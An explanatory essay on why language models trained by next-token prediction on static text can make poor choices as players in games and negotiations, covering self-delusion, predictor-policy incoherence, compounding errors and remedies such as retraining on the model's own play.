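# Language models trained on static text as players among other agents: what pretraining leaves out, and what prompts and algorithms recover

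## What is a language model trained to do, and what does playing with others require?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and its developers set most of them by running the network over an enormous body of finished writing. Developers now also use these models as agents, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define in *Agentic Large Language Models* as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. Some agents assist a single person, while others bargain, compete or share work with other agents, human or artificial.

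Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such encounters. It defines a game as any situation in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose, so auctions and wage negotiations are games, as chess is. A language model learns from static text, which doesn't change in response to the model's output as other players do. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model trained this way can make good choices when playing with others and, where it can't, how much a better prompt or a helper program improves them.

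### From text to a released model

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains next-token prediction with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and gives a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "chocolate", which is 0.69 if the probability is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The loss is the average of this number over all the tokens in the text, and training makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss.

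Two properties of this procedure matter for play. First, as Kasy (2027) shows in *Foundations of machine learning*, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. An ideal predictor therefore reproduces how often each continuation occurs, whether or not the common continuation is a good one. Second, training uses teacher forcing. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the next input is always the token that came next in the document, whatever the model predicted. A bad guess raises the loss at that position but doesn't change the next input. The model's own output becomes its input only when the finished model generates text.

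Pretraining is the long first stage of training. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and Kasy's running example, this stage covers 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and papers. Two shorter stages with the same objective follow, and the result is a base model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the varied methods of modern AI as mostly ways of using such a predictor.

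Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods. Supervised fine-tuning applies the next-token loss to example answers. Preference tuning pushes the model toward answers that human or AI judges prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt a task and a program check the result.

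Reinforcement learning means learning from scored attempts. A model that tries a sum might get +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the update makes outputs like those that scored well more likely. When no program can check the answer, a second model can supply the score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the model generates completions, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights.

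In in-context learning, the user puts examples or other information in the prompt, which changes the model's output but not its weights. Prompts can help a player only in this way. For example, a model may forecast round 21 of a game differently if the prompt includes a record of the first twenty rounds.

Released models are trained to do much more than predict text. Lambert shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%, though the figures for later quarters are projections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the pretraining loss does not reflect any of this later training. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*,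 relays Anthropic's figures for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's general capability index. The account is second-hand and the index does not measure strategic play, but differences in pretraining loss cannot explain such a wide spread in scores.

When a released model plays a game badly, the cause may be pretraining, but it may also be the example answers, the judges' preference for agreeable replies, or the prompt. Good play is just as hard to attribute. Van Duijn and colleagues call it an open question whether pretraining or post-training matters more, and whether post-training adds knowledge or only makes existing knowledge usable.

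Reinforcement learning also does not necessarily involve playing with others. Interactive training, in the sense relevant here, requires other agents that respond to the model, so error messages from a compiler do not count. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart that sorts one million training attempts from a single day into eight kinds of problem, from instruction following (a median of two minutes and one turn) to software engineering (93 minutes and 249 turns). The model acts and gets feedback in all eight, but none is a game against an opponent. The chart covers one company on one day, and other laboratories may do otherwise.

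### The vocabulary of games

The prisoner's dilemma introduces most of the terms used here. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. These numbers, called payoffs, stand for whatever the players care about.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the others will do. Here defecting is the best response to either choice, since it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is this game's only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated.

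A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation the player might face. In a single-round game, "defect" is a whole strategy. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, so a strategy can depend on earlier moves. For example, a player can cooperate at first and then copy the other player's previous move. Anyone who defects against this strategy does worse in the next round, because the other player defects in return.

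Some games also involve hidden information. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards and has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each hand the opponent might hold. A player may also not know the opponent's strategy, even when every move is visible.

Language models can be described in these terms fairly easily. In *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*, Liu, Sun and Li (2024) treat the user and the model as the two players, the text so far as the state of the game, the next token as an action, and the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a strategy. The game is purely adversarial if the players' payoffs always sum to zero and purely cooperative if their payoffs are identical. Most bargaining lies between, because the parties can increase the total by cooperating but compete over how to divide it. On this view, pretraining amounts to cloning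 an "average" player from a huge set of logs, and the average player is not an ideal one. This is an analogy from a position paper, and it is loose in places because most documents don't mark whose turn it is. It does show an awkward feature of learning from text, which a small example can illustrate.

### One partner, three tasks

In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at once. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose a partner plays Rock 80% of the time, Paper 10% and Scissors 10%, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

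| Own move | Against Rock (80%) | Against Paper (10%) | Against Scissors (10%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.7 |

Predicting the partner means assigning the three moves probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. This forecast has an average loss of 0.64 per round, compared with 1.10 for a forecast that gives each move a third. No forecast does better, because the remaining loss comes from the partner's own randomness. Prediction can also be the whole task, as in *Observer, Not Player* (2025), where language models watch rock-paper-scissors instead of playing it. The 19 possible strategies include Pure Scissors, a Rock-biased strategy (50% rock, 25% each for paper and scissors) and reactive policies such as Copy-Last.

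The best response to this partner is to play Paper every time, which yields an average of 0.7 a round. The forecast gives Paper only a 10% probability. To choose the best move from the forecast, a player also needs to know the payoffs and calculate the last column of the table.

A player who imitates this partner also plays Rock 80% of the time, and earns 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−0.7) = 0 per round on average. Because the game is symmetric, a perfect copy can only break even against the original, and it would lose 0.7 a round to a player who always chose Paper.

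Prediction and imitation use the same three numbers, so they are easy to confuse in a language model. Given a transcript of this partner's games, a well-trained base model should predict the partner's next move with probabilities near 80, 10 and 10 percent. If the model then chooses its own move by sampling from those probabilities, it is imitating the partner.

Suppose that after ten rounds of Paper, which gain 7 points on average, the partner notices the pattern and switches to Scissors. Each further round of Paper loses 1 point, so seven such rounds wipe out the average gain. A forecast that still gives Scissors 10% now has a prediction loss of 2.30 each round, because it was accurate about a partner whom nobody had yet exploited. The best response is now Rock, until the partner switches to Paper, and so on. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, giving each move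 a probability of one third. A player who does so averages 0 against anybody, which is safe but gives up the 0.7 points a round that Paper would average against the original partner.

*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a partner of this kind, a bot from an experiment by Brockbank and Vul. The bot sorts each of a player's moves by whether it repeats the previous move, goes a step up from it (Paper after Rock) or goes a step down (Scissors after Rock). It counts how often the player uses each pattern, predicts the most common one and plays the move that beats it. Each use of a pattern adds one to its count, so the chance of winning with that pattern in the next round either stays the same or falls. The study starts from the records of 21 people who each played 300 rounds against the bot. After round 100, a procedure picks the player's moves instead. From then on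 the bot has to compute new replies, because the recorded ones were responses to the human's moves and can't show how it would have responded to a different sequence.

### What interaction adds to prediction

A player's actions change the data it sees later. In the game, playing Paper several times in a row leads the partner to play Scissors, and a player who never tries Paper won't see that response. Under teacher forcing, by contrast, the next token of the document is the same whatever the model predicted.

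The other players are learning as well. Liu and colleagues point out that if the other player's policy never changes, that player is part of the environment, and finding a good reply is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. Once both players learn, each has to adapt to a player that is changing in response to it. A model encounters this when it trains on interaction, including self-play, in which it plays copies of itself. A transcript can show two people adapting to each other, but they don't adapt to the model that is trained on it.

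Success is a matter of payoff, and likelihood is at best a means to it. In the table with which Liu and colleagues line up the two fields, the place that reward holds in reinforcement learning belongs, in language modelling, to the log-probability of the next token. The rock-paper-scissors numbers show how far these can separate. The perfect forecaster who plays by imitation earns nothing. A sloppy forecaster who puts the partner at 50, 25 and 25 has a worse loss, 0.83, but still works out that Paper is best and collects the full 0.7. (When the partner adapts, a common yardstick is regret, the shortfall against the best single fixed move in hindsight.)

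Training for likelihood and training for payoff are less distinct mathematically than they may seem. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Zanette (2026) rewrites suitable reinforcement learning objectives as likelihood fitting, with targets that the model's own output helps to produce. A single system then trains on both static data and reinforcement learning output. If that is right, the kind of loss function matters less than whether the model's own actions helped to generate the data and whether payoffs decided which actions to reinforce.

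### Two questions to keep apart

The example makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that pretraining on static text fails to teach some part of playing well, or teaches it badly. Human writing does include annotated chess games, accounts of negotiations and game theory textbooks, and a model that can predict a strong player's next move has learned something about strong play. A clear answer has to come from theory or from base models, because the later training of released models makes it hard to tell what pretraining taught them.

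If there is a gap, even a serious one might be easy to close without interactive training. Against the partner who never changes, the forecast and the payoffs fit into a short prompt, and simple arithmetic is enough to choose Paper. Against the partner who adapts, choosing a move also requires estimating how many rounds of Paper will pass before the partner switches to Scissors, which the payoff table doesn't show.

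## Does static text contain the interaction a player needs to learn from?

A player might learn from records of other people's games how soon the adaptive rock-paper-scissors partner stops playing Rock, but that depends on what the records contain. People have written a great deal about bargaining, gambling and competing, and researchers disagree about how much of the skill a reader can learn from it.

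### What writing leaves out

Ankit Maloo's February 2026 essay for the newsletter Latent Space, *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, makes the pessimistic case with an office message. A new employee wants Priya, an overloaded designer, to review some mockups. A chatbot drafts a courteous note that says there is no rush, and a friend in finance approves it based on the wording. A colleague with three years at the company predicts that Priya, who sorts her messages by urgency, will leave this one at the bottom. The colleague suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday and naming the exact problem instead.

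Ankit calls text "the residue of action". An investor who publishes a thesis doesn't usually say how much money depends on it, how the timing of the purchases hid the plan, or what happens if the thesis proves wrong. Poker records have similar gaps. If a player bets heavily and everyone folds, the cards go back face down, and the record of the hand looks the same whether or not the bet was a bluff. The record also omits the smaller bet the player considered and how the others would have responded to it.

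A reader can't fill these gaps by trying something, because the text never reacts. In a market, by contrast, a trader who acts on a pattern in prices helps to destroy it, because other traders notice and copy the trade. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

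Ankit limits his claim to some kinds of work. He thinks language models are well placed in programming, mathematics and translation because the rules are explicit and nobody is trying to counter the answer. He compares these fields to chess, while negotiation and litigation are more like poker. Many jobs mix the two kinds of work. A software engineer, for example, may write code against fixed rules and also have to guess what a reviewer will object to.

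Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue more broadly that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but that going further requires data generated by an agent's own actions and rewards that measure consequences. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by someone who has eaten the cake rather than by an expert who has only read the recipe. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. They also point to AlphaZero, which found strategies in chess and Go that were new to human players and therefore absent from records of human games.

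Programs have mastered games from backgammon to poker through self-play, which is good evidence that interaction can teach play where a simulator supplies clear rules and scores. It is weaker evidence that text can't, because those programs didn't compete against a predictor with access to everything people have written about poker. AlphaProof's proof checker responds to the program but isn't an opponent. Ankit offers no experiment, and his best example partly undermines his argument, because he explains in one paragraph how a busy colleague reads "no rush", and a language model can train on that paragraph. The text still lacks Priya's workload this week, but a human newcomer wouldn't know it either.

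### What writing does contain

Many documents record both sides of an exchange. Court transcripts include questions and answers, and chess databases include every move and the result. Memoirs and strategy manuals sometimes reveal what a player was hiding. A model trained on a negotiation transcript has to predict both the offers and the replies.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, puts this into a formula. Let *h* be the history so far, *g* the task, *a* the next action and *o* what the agent observes afterwards. Then

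p(a, o | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o | h, a, g)

The first factor on the right is the policy. The second is the probability of each response to an action, and a model of it is one kind of world model. If a document lists actions and responses in order, next-token prediction fits both factors with the same loss. In the example, a player needs to know the probability that the partner plays Scissors after a run of Papers, which is part of the second factor.

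Sutton told Patel that language models have no prediction of what a person will say in reply to them. That seems wrong as a description of pretraining on two-sided transcripts. His further claim, that a surprising reply doesn't change the model, is more defensible, at least if he means the model's weights. Zhu cautions that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long interactions. A model can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the situation.

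A formula can describe what an ideal predictor would learn, but a real network might rely on shallower tricks. The usual evidence against this comes from the board game Othello, where researchers trained a network only on lists of moves and found that they could read the position of every piece from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) concludes that tokens are only the interface and that the world model is in the activations. He also sees a practical reason to start from text, since he estimates that there are about ten trillion tokens available, compared with roughly a billion samples from robots, simulators and other settings that record which action caused which change.

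*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives the sceptical reply that machine-learning systems have often succeeded through heuristics specific to their training data. One system that played a game with a paddle, a ball and bricks apparently relied on pixel patterns, without any general notion of a paddle or a ball.

Even if Dubois is right about the Othello result, it doesn't settle much about opponents. The list of moves fully determines the board, so the text already contained that information in another form. Because moves don't determine an opponent's cards or remaining patience, a reader can at best form a belief about them. The more relevant evidence for that is about whether models infer things about the people behind the text.

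*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting text can sometimes infer partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the model writes. Its simplest demonstration is an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three kinds of author. A-authors believe one set of statements, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them without author labels.

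A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. No article named its author's type, but inferring it helps predict the remaining statements, so training the network to predict text was enough to teach it to infer the type.

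Andreas finds the same thing in less artificial data. Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, and forcing that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

An opponent's strategy is also a hidden variable. Inferring from twenty rounds whether an opponent is Rock-biased or copies the last move is much like inferring which author wrote an article. But the encyclopedia's authors never respond to the reader, and none of them changes type halfway through. Andreas says that the evidence covers narrow aspects of belief and desire. He adds that planning algorithms often search many branches of possible futures, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't in general imitate in one pass. He expects text-only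 pretraining to provide a base for more efficient interactive training later.

Patel suggested nearly the same view to Sutton, that imitation gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton rejected it because he thought prior knowledge has to be about something, and next-token prediction has no goal that would make one action right and another wrong. This objection is much weaker in a game, because the payoffs determine which actions are better, and a developer can introduce those payoffs after pretraining.

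### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how much an agent can learn by watching. They asked whether someone could become a scientist just by reading a textbook about past experiments. Their first task has five variables, A to E, connected by cause-and-effect links that change with every episode. The agent first has enough moves to set each variable once and see what happens to the others. It then gets a cue naming the variable it has to make as large as possible.

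During training, the agent learned to predict an expert program's moves and made none of its own. The expert set each variable in turn, worked out how the variables were linked, and then chose the best action. This is close to pretraining on a transcript, except that the expert was optimal and the supply of new episodes was unlimited.

The researchers removed from the training data every system in which D affected E, even indirectly. They then let the agent act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. To succeed, it had to set D, observe the change in E, and set D again when cued to make E large. It earned nearly the maximum reward. Simple rules can also score well on this task, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with four of them, including one that repeats whichever action had produced the highest value and two that use only correlations. The agent's choices matched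 the optimal strategy better than any of these rules.

In a harder version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even with sets of variables it had never seen an expert test. A follow-up experiment showed that observing at test time wasn't enough and that the agent had to act. So the agent could learn from records how to investigate, but it had to discover the facts of each new system for itself.

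Explanations mattered more as the tasks became harder. In one task, the agent got a reward for picking the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture. It wasn't told which feature counted, but it could transform objects to find out. The training episodes included sentences explaining the outcome, for instance that the hidden feature was shape. Agents that had to predict both these sentences and the expert's moves learned and generalised better. In a variant, the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three features, so agents couldn't tell from the moves and rewards which one mattered. They later chose by the feature their explanations had mentioned, such as shape or texture.

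The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and no post-training, so its abilities came only from pretraining and the prompt. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the hidden feature was always one of the same two. The model could then run the experiments and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples for good performance on the first two features, so the result shows what the model could do with a strong prompt.

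Lampinen and colleagues conclude that passive data needn't be purely observational. A scientific paper, for example, lets its readers learn from an intervention somebody else made. This answers the claim that a model can't learn how to investigate from text. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn to play from text, because the links between the variables stayed fixed while the agent tested them, whereas a poker player who notices a test can give a misleading answer. Lampinen and colleagues also expect active training to produce more robust strategies than passive training.

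### Three complaints about text, and how to test them

Ankit, like many others, treats three complaints as one. The first is that text leaves out private information and the consequences of moves that nobody made. The second is that the data come from other people's choices, so they don't show what the model's own actions would lead to. The third is that training favours likely text, or text that a human rater approves of, over actions that lead to better outcomes for the player.

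Records can contain a lot of interaction and still lack the part a player needs to learn from, as the adaptive partner shows. Suppose 21 people each play 300 rounds against the partner, choosing at random, and every move is published. The records contain 6,300 rounds, but the partner switches to Scissors only after its opponent plays Paper ten times in a row. Such a run could begin at 6,111 places in the records, with a probability of 1 in 59,049 at each, so the expected number of runs is about 0.1. The switch is probably missing from the records because of how these people chose to play. A model that could choose its own moves might find it in ten rounds by playing Paper each time.

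If we add a few people who always play Paper, the records show the switch, and a model can learn to predict it. The objective is still a problem, since a model that imitates these records will play like a mixture of everyone in them.

Comparing a self-play program with a text predictor can't show which complaint is right, because the two differ in all three respects. AlphaProof is similarly ambiguous evidence because it both made its own attempts and received a reward for success. A useful experiment would change one of these factors at a time.

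Researchers could test the complaint about content by adding the hidden cards, the rejected options or the players' explanations to a fixed set of game records, while still training the model only to predict. If the model then plays better, the original records lacked something it needed. Lampinen and colleagues' comparison with and without explanations is a test of this kind, and its results support the complaint, though only in small artificial tasks.

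A test of whether it matters who made the choices would have the model act and then learn to predict what followed, with no reward for winning. Two methods come close. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents learn from the states that their own actions lead to, without external rewards. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the reward comes from interaction, but it is for predicting the next state correctly rather than for a payoff. In one benchmark, that state includes a user's reply.

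A gain from this kind of training could have another cause, such as extra practice with the task's format. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) includes a control that compares training on the observation that actually followed the action with training on a mismatched one. If both versions help equally, the benefit can't come from learning what actions lead to.

The objective is, in principle, the easiest of the three to isolate. Researchers would train on the same records but give more weight to moves that led to high payoffs. Fine-tuning on winners' transcripts is a crude version of this. If the reweighted model plays better than one trained with equal weight on every move, the objective was at least part of the problem. But the first set of records probably lacks a run of ten Papers. If so, reweighting couldn't teach the model about the switch, because the records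 would contain no example of it.

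## Why can an accurate predictor of actions choose bad ones?

Even with enough games on record to predict the recorded players as well as possible, including rare runs of Paper, a model can still choose badly when its predictions become its own moves. Two causes of this, self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence, affect even a perfect predictor. Real predictors also make small errors, which can multiply over a long game.

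### Treating a guess as evidence

Suppose a seller knows from earlier dealings that a buyer has a large budget, and so opens with a high price. The transcript omits those dealings, but a reader can reasonably infer from the price that the buyer is rich. A model playing the seller has no such information about its buyer. It samples an opening price from those that recorded sellers used, and the price happens to be high. The model then computes its next tokens from text that includes this price, which counts as a sign of a rich buyer, just as it did in the transcripts.

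Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Their example is an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and goes back to cheeseburgers at the next question. The underlying problem is a confounder, a hidden fact that influenced both the recorded action and what happened next.

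A small cooperation game shows how large the effect can be. A partner follows convention A or convention B with equal probability. The recorded experts know which one and match it 90% of the time. A model that doesn't know outputs A, and the round fails. A failure has probability 0.3 if the convention is A and 0.7 if it is B. Let *c* be the convention, *a* the action and *o* the outcome. A sequence predictor conditions on everything in the text, including its own action:

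P(c | a, o) ∝ P(c) × P(a | c) × P(o | c, a)

The sign ∝ means we still have to scale the results for A and B so that they add up to 1. For A the product is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.035. The belief in A is therefore 0.135 / 0.170, or about 0.79.

The mistake is in the middle factor, P(a | c), which is the probability that an informed expert would play A. No informed expert chose this action. Causal inference writes do(a) for an action that somebody sets without regard to the hidden fact, which is called an intervention, and the corresponding formula leaves that factor out:

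P(c | do(a), o) ∝ P(c) × P(o | c, a)

The products are now 0.15 and 0.35, so the correct belief in A is 0.30. The failure should have lowered the probability of A, but conditioning raised it.

If the model next plays what it predicts an expert would play, it chooses A again with probability 0.74. With the correct belief, this would be 0.34. Further failures don't help:

| Failures in a row after playing A | Belief in A, own actions as evidence | Correct belief in A |
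|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Each time the model plays A, the odds that the convention is A rise by a factor of 9, because experts play A nine times as often under convention A as under convention B. Each failure divides those odds by only 7/3. A failed play of A would lower the odds overall only if failure were more than nine times as likely under B as under A.

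Ortega and colleagues ran a version with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert played the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that conditioned on its own moves settled on a wrong machine in two out of three runs. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the imitator treated its moves as interventions, it settled on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic is the same as in the cooperation game. Each play of a machine multiplies the odds that it, rather than any given other machine, is the best by 6, and a missed payout divides those odds by only 3.

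*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a similar game, with some noise levels, the imitator picked one of five options at random and was still repeating it after 2,000 steps of feedback, so it did no better than chance. A slight change in the noise could make the same method match the expert. An imitator that left its own actions out of the inference matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Imitation worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes. This makes sense because a less reliable expert's actions reveal less about the hidden fact, so an imitator that misreads its own actions is misled less.

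In language, the hidden fact can be anything the writers knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know the name, so the guess now looks like evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and the model may commit to it further in later sentences.

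They also measured the effect in a small network that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and five changed. The recorded experts knew the whole code, but the network couldn't know the five changing positions. After flipping those switches, it still tended to predict that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. The gap between its predictions and the true probabilities was 1.39 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The researchers then let the network play, recorded whether the lock opened, and trained it on those games. This made the network much less overconfident, reducing the gap to 0.18, but its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

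### A good move with a bad record

A chess player who gives up a pawn in the opening often has to find several good moves afterwards to justify it. If most people who try such a sacrifice go wrong later, it will have a poor record in a database of games. A model that picks moves by their record will tend to avoid the sacrifice, even if it could find all the later moves, because its choice depends on how ordinary players would continue rather than on how it would continue itself. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

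Their example is a card game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The reward is 1 for three diamonds, 1 with probability 1/2 for any sequence that starts with a heart, and 0 for everything else. The best plan is to pick a diamond every round.

Suppose a model learns from players who pick cards at random, and someone asks it for the first card of a successful game. A random player who starts with a diamond has a 1/4 chance of picking the two more diamonds needed to succeed, while one who starts with a heart succeeds half the time. One third of the successful games therefore start with a diamond and two thirds with a heart, and the model picks its first card in those proportions. Yet after a diamond, the model would always pick two more, because every successful game that starts with a diamond continues that way.

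This model earns 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67 on average. A plain copy of the random players earns 0.375, so asking for success raises the payoff a lot. But the model still falls short of the available payoff by a third, and more records of the same players won't fix that.

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, attribute the bad choices to confusing two questions: which action leads to success if later choices follow the habits in the records, and which does if they follow the player's own policy. A player needs the answer to the second. They add that answering it correctly doesn't guarantee optimal play, since a policy can fit its own future moves and still not maximise the payoff.

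The proposed fix is to let the model play and retrain it on the games that succeed. In the card game, the model always succeeds when it starts with a diamond and half the time when it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, raising its probability from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on optimal play in finite games that end in success or failure, provided the initial model gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof assumes that the environment responds to a given action with fixed probabilities, which isn't true of a partner who is also learning.

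The researchers tested the repair on noughts and crosses, against an opponent who moved at random. A small network learned from all 255,168 possible games and then had to produce a winner's moves. Counting a draw as half a win, it averaged 0.71 when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. Its average when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games used for retraining. With the model moving first, the researchers' measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Their theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit. The experiment is good evidence that retraining improved play, but only weak evidence that it did so by removing incoherence.

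Karwowski and Douglas show that in games without chance, retraining has the same effect as lowering the policy's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the policy favours the actions with the best prospects. A developer can approximate this effect by sampling many attempts and keeping the best. This works for a puzzle but not for a negotiation, where the negotiator can't make twenty offers to the same buyer and then withdraw all but one.

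Asking a model for success causes a different problem when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a safe move always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Every record with a payoff of 10 contains the gamble, so a model that has to continue such a record will gamble and earn 0.1 on average. Karwowski and Douglas cite earlier theory and experiments in which models failed in this way. In a game, an opponent's blunder is also luck, and a collection of quick wins includes games in which the loser blundered.

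### How small errors add up

Self-delusion and incoherence would remain even if the model predicted perfectly. A real model also makes mistakes, and they do more damage in play than in training. Under teacher forcing, the next input comes from the recorded text even when the model guesses wrong. In a game, a wrong move can lead to a position that the recorded experts rarely reached. The model has few examples of such positions to learn from, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

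Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell give the bound as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the probability of a mistake in positions the expert reaches. The square appears because errors can spread. If ε is 0.001 and the model gets every move wrong after its first mistake, it makes an average of 4.9 mistakes in a 100-move game and 18.8 in a 200-move game. If errors didn't spread, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

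An algorithm called DAgger addresses this problem by having the learner play while an expert supplies the move they would have made in each position the learner reaches. The learner then trains on these positions together with the original games, and the process repeats. The extra loss is now roughly uTε, where ε is measured in the learner's own positions and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if an expert can recover within a few moves, but if a single insult ends the negotiation for good, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

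The quadratic bound is a worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder when choices are discrete, such as board game moves or tokens. It cites work in which changing the loss alone removed the harmful dependence on length. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure.

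*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares ways of imitating an expert who has extra information. Plain imitation got much worse as tasks got longer, while DAgger declined less. In an earlier experiment on similar tasks, where the learner could represent the expert's policy, length made little difference. Errors are therefore more likely to compound because the learner can't represent the expert's policy than because it has seen too few examples. A player without the expert's information can't represent that policy however many games it studies, which suggests that hidden facts also make compounding worse.

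Language models show a related effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect with an error-free history, did worse with one that contained errors.

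The researchers scored each update separately and didn't count errors inherited from an earlier total, so ordinary compounding doesn't explain this result. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue its context will continue the errors too. This resembles Andreas's encyclopedia, where the network inferred the type of author from earlier statements, because the earlier answers here look like a careless person's work.

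### When the failures don't arise

Self-delusion requires a hidden fact that influenced the recorded actions. If the recorded players had only the information the model has, P(a | c) is the same for both conventions, so it cancels out and the two formulas agree. This explains how the agent in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment could learn to investigate from records alone. Their expert also had to find out how the variables were linked, so its actions revealed nothing that the agent couldn't see. One conjecture that follows from the formula is that a language model might get a similar benefit from a prompt that makes clear the player is guessing, if its pretraining text included enough people who guessed.

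Clear feedback also limits the damage. If a failure had probability 0.01 under A and 0.99 under B, the model's belief in A after one failure would be 0.08 instead of the correct 0.01, but it would switch either way. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains.

Training on data from the model's own play removes the cause of self-delusion, because the model chose those actions without knowing the hidden fact. But the data must include real responses to those actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a developer only adds the model's output to its training text, retraining will confirm the model's delusions.

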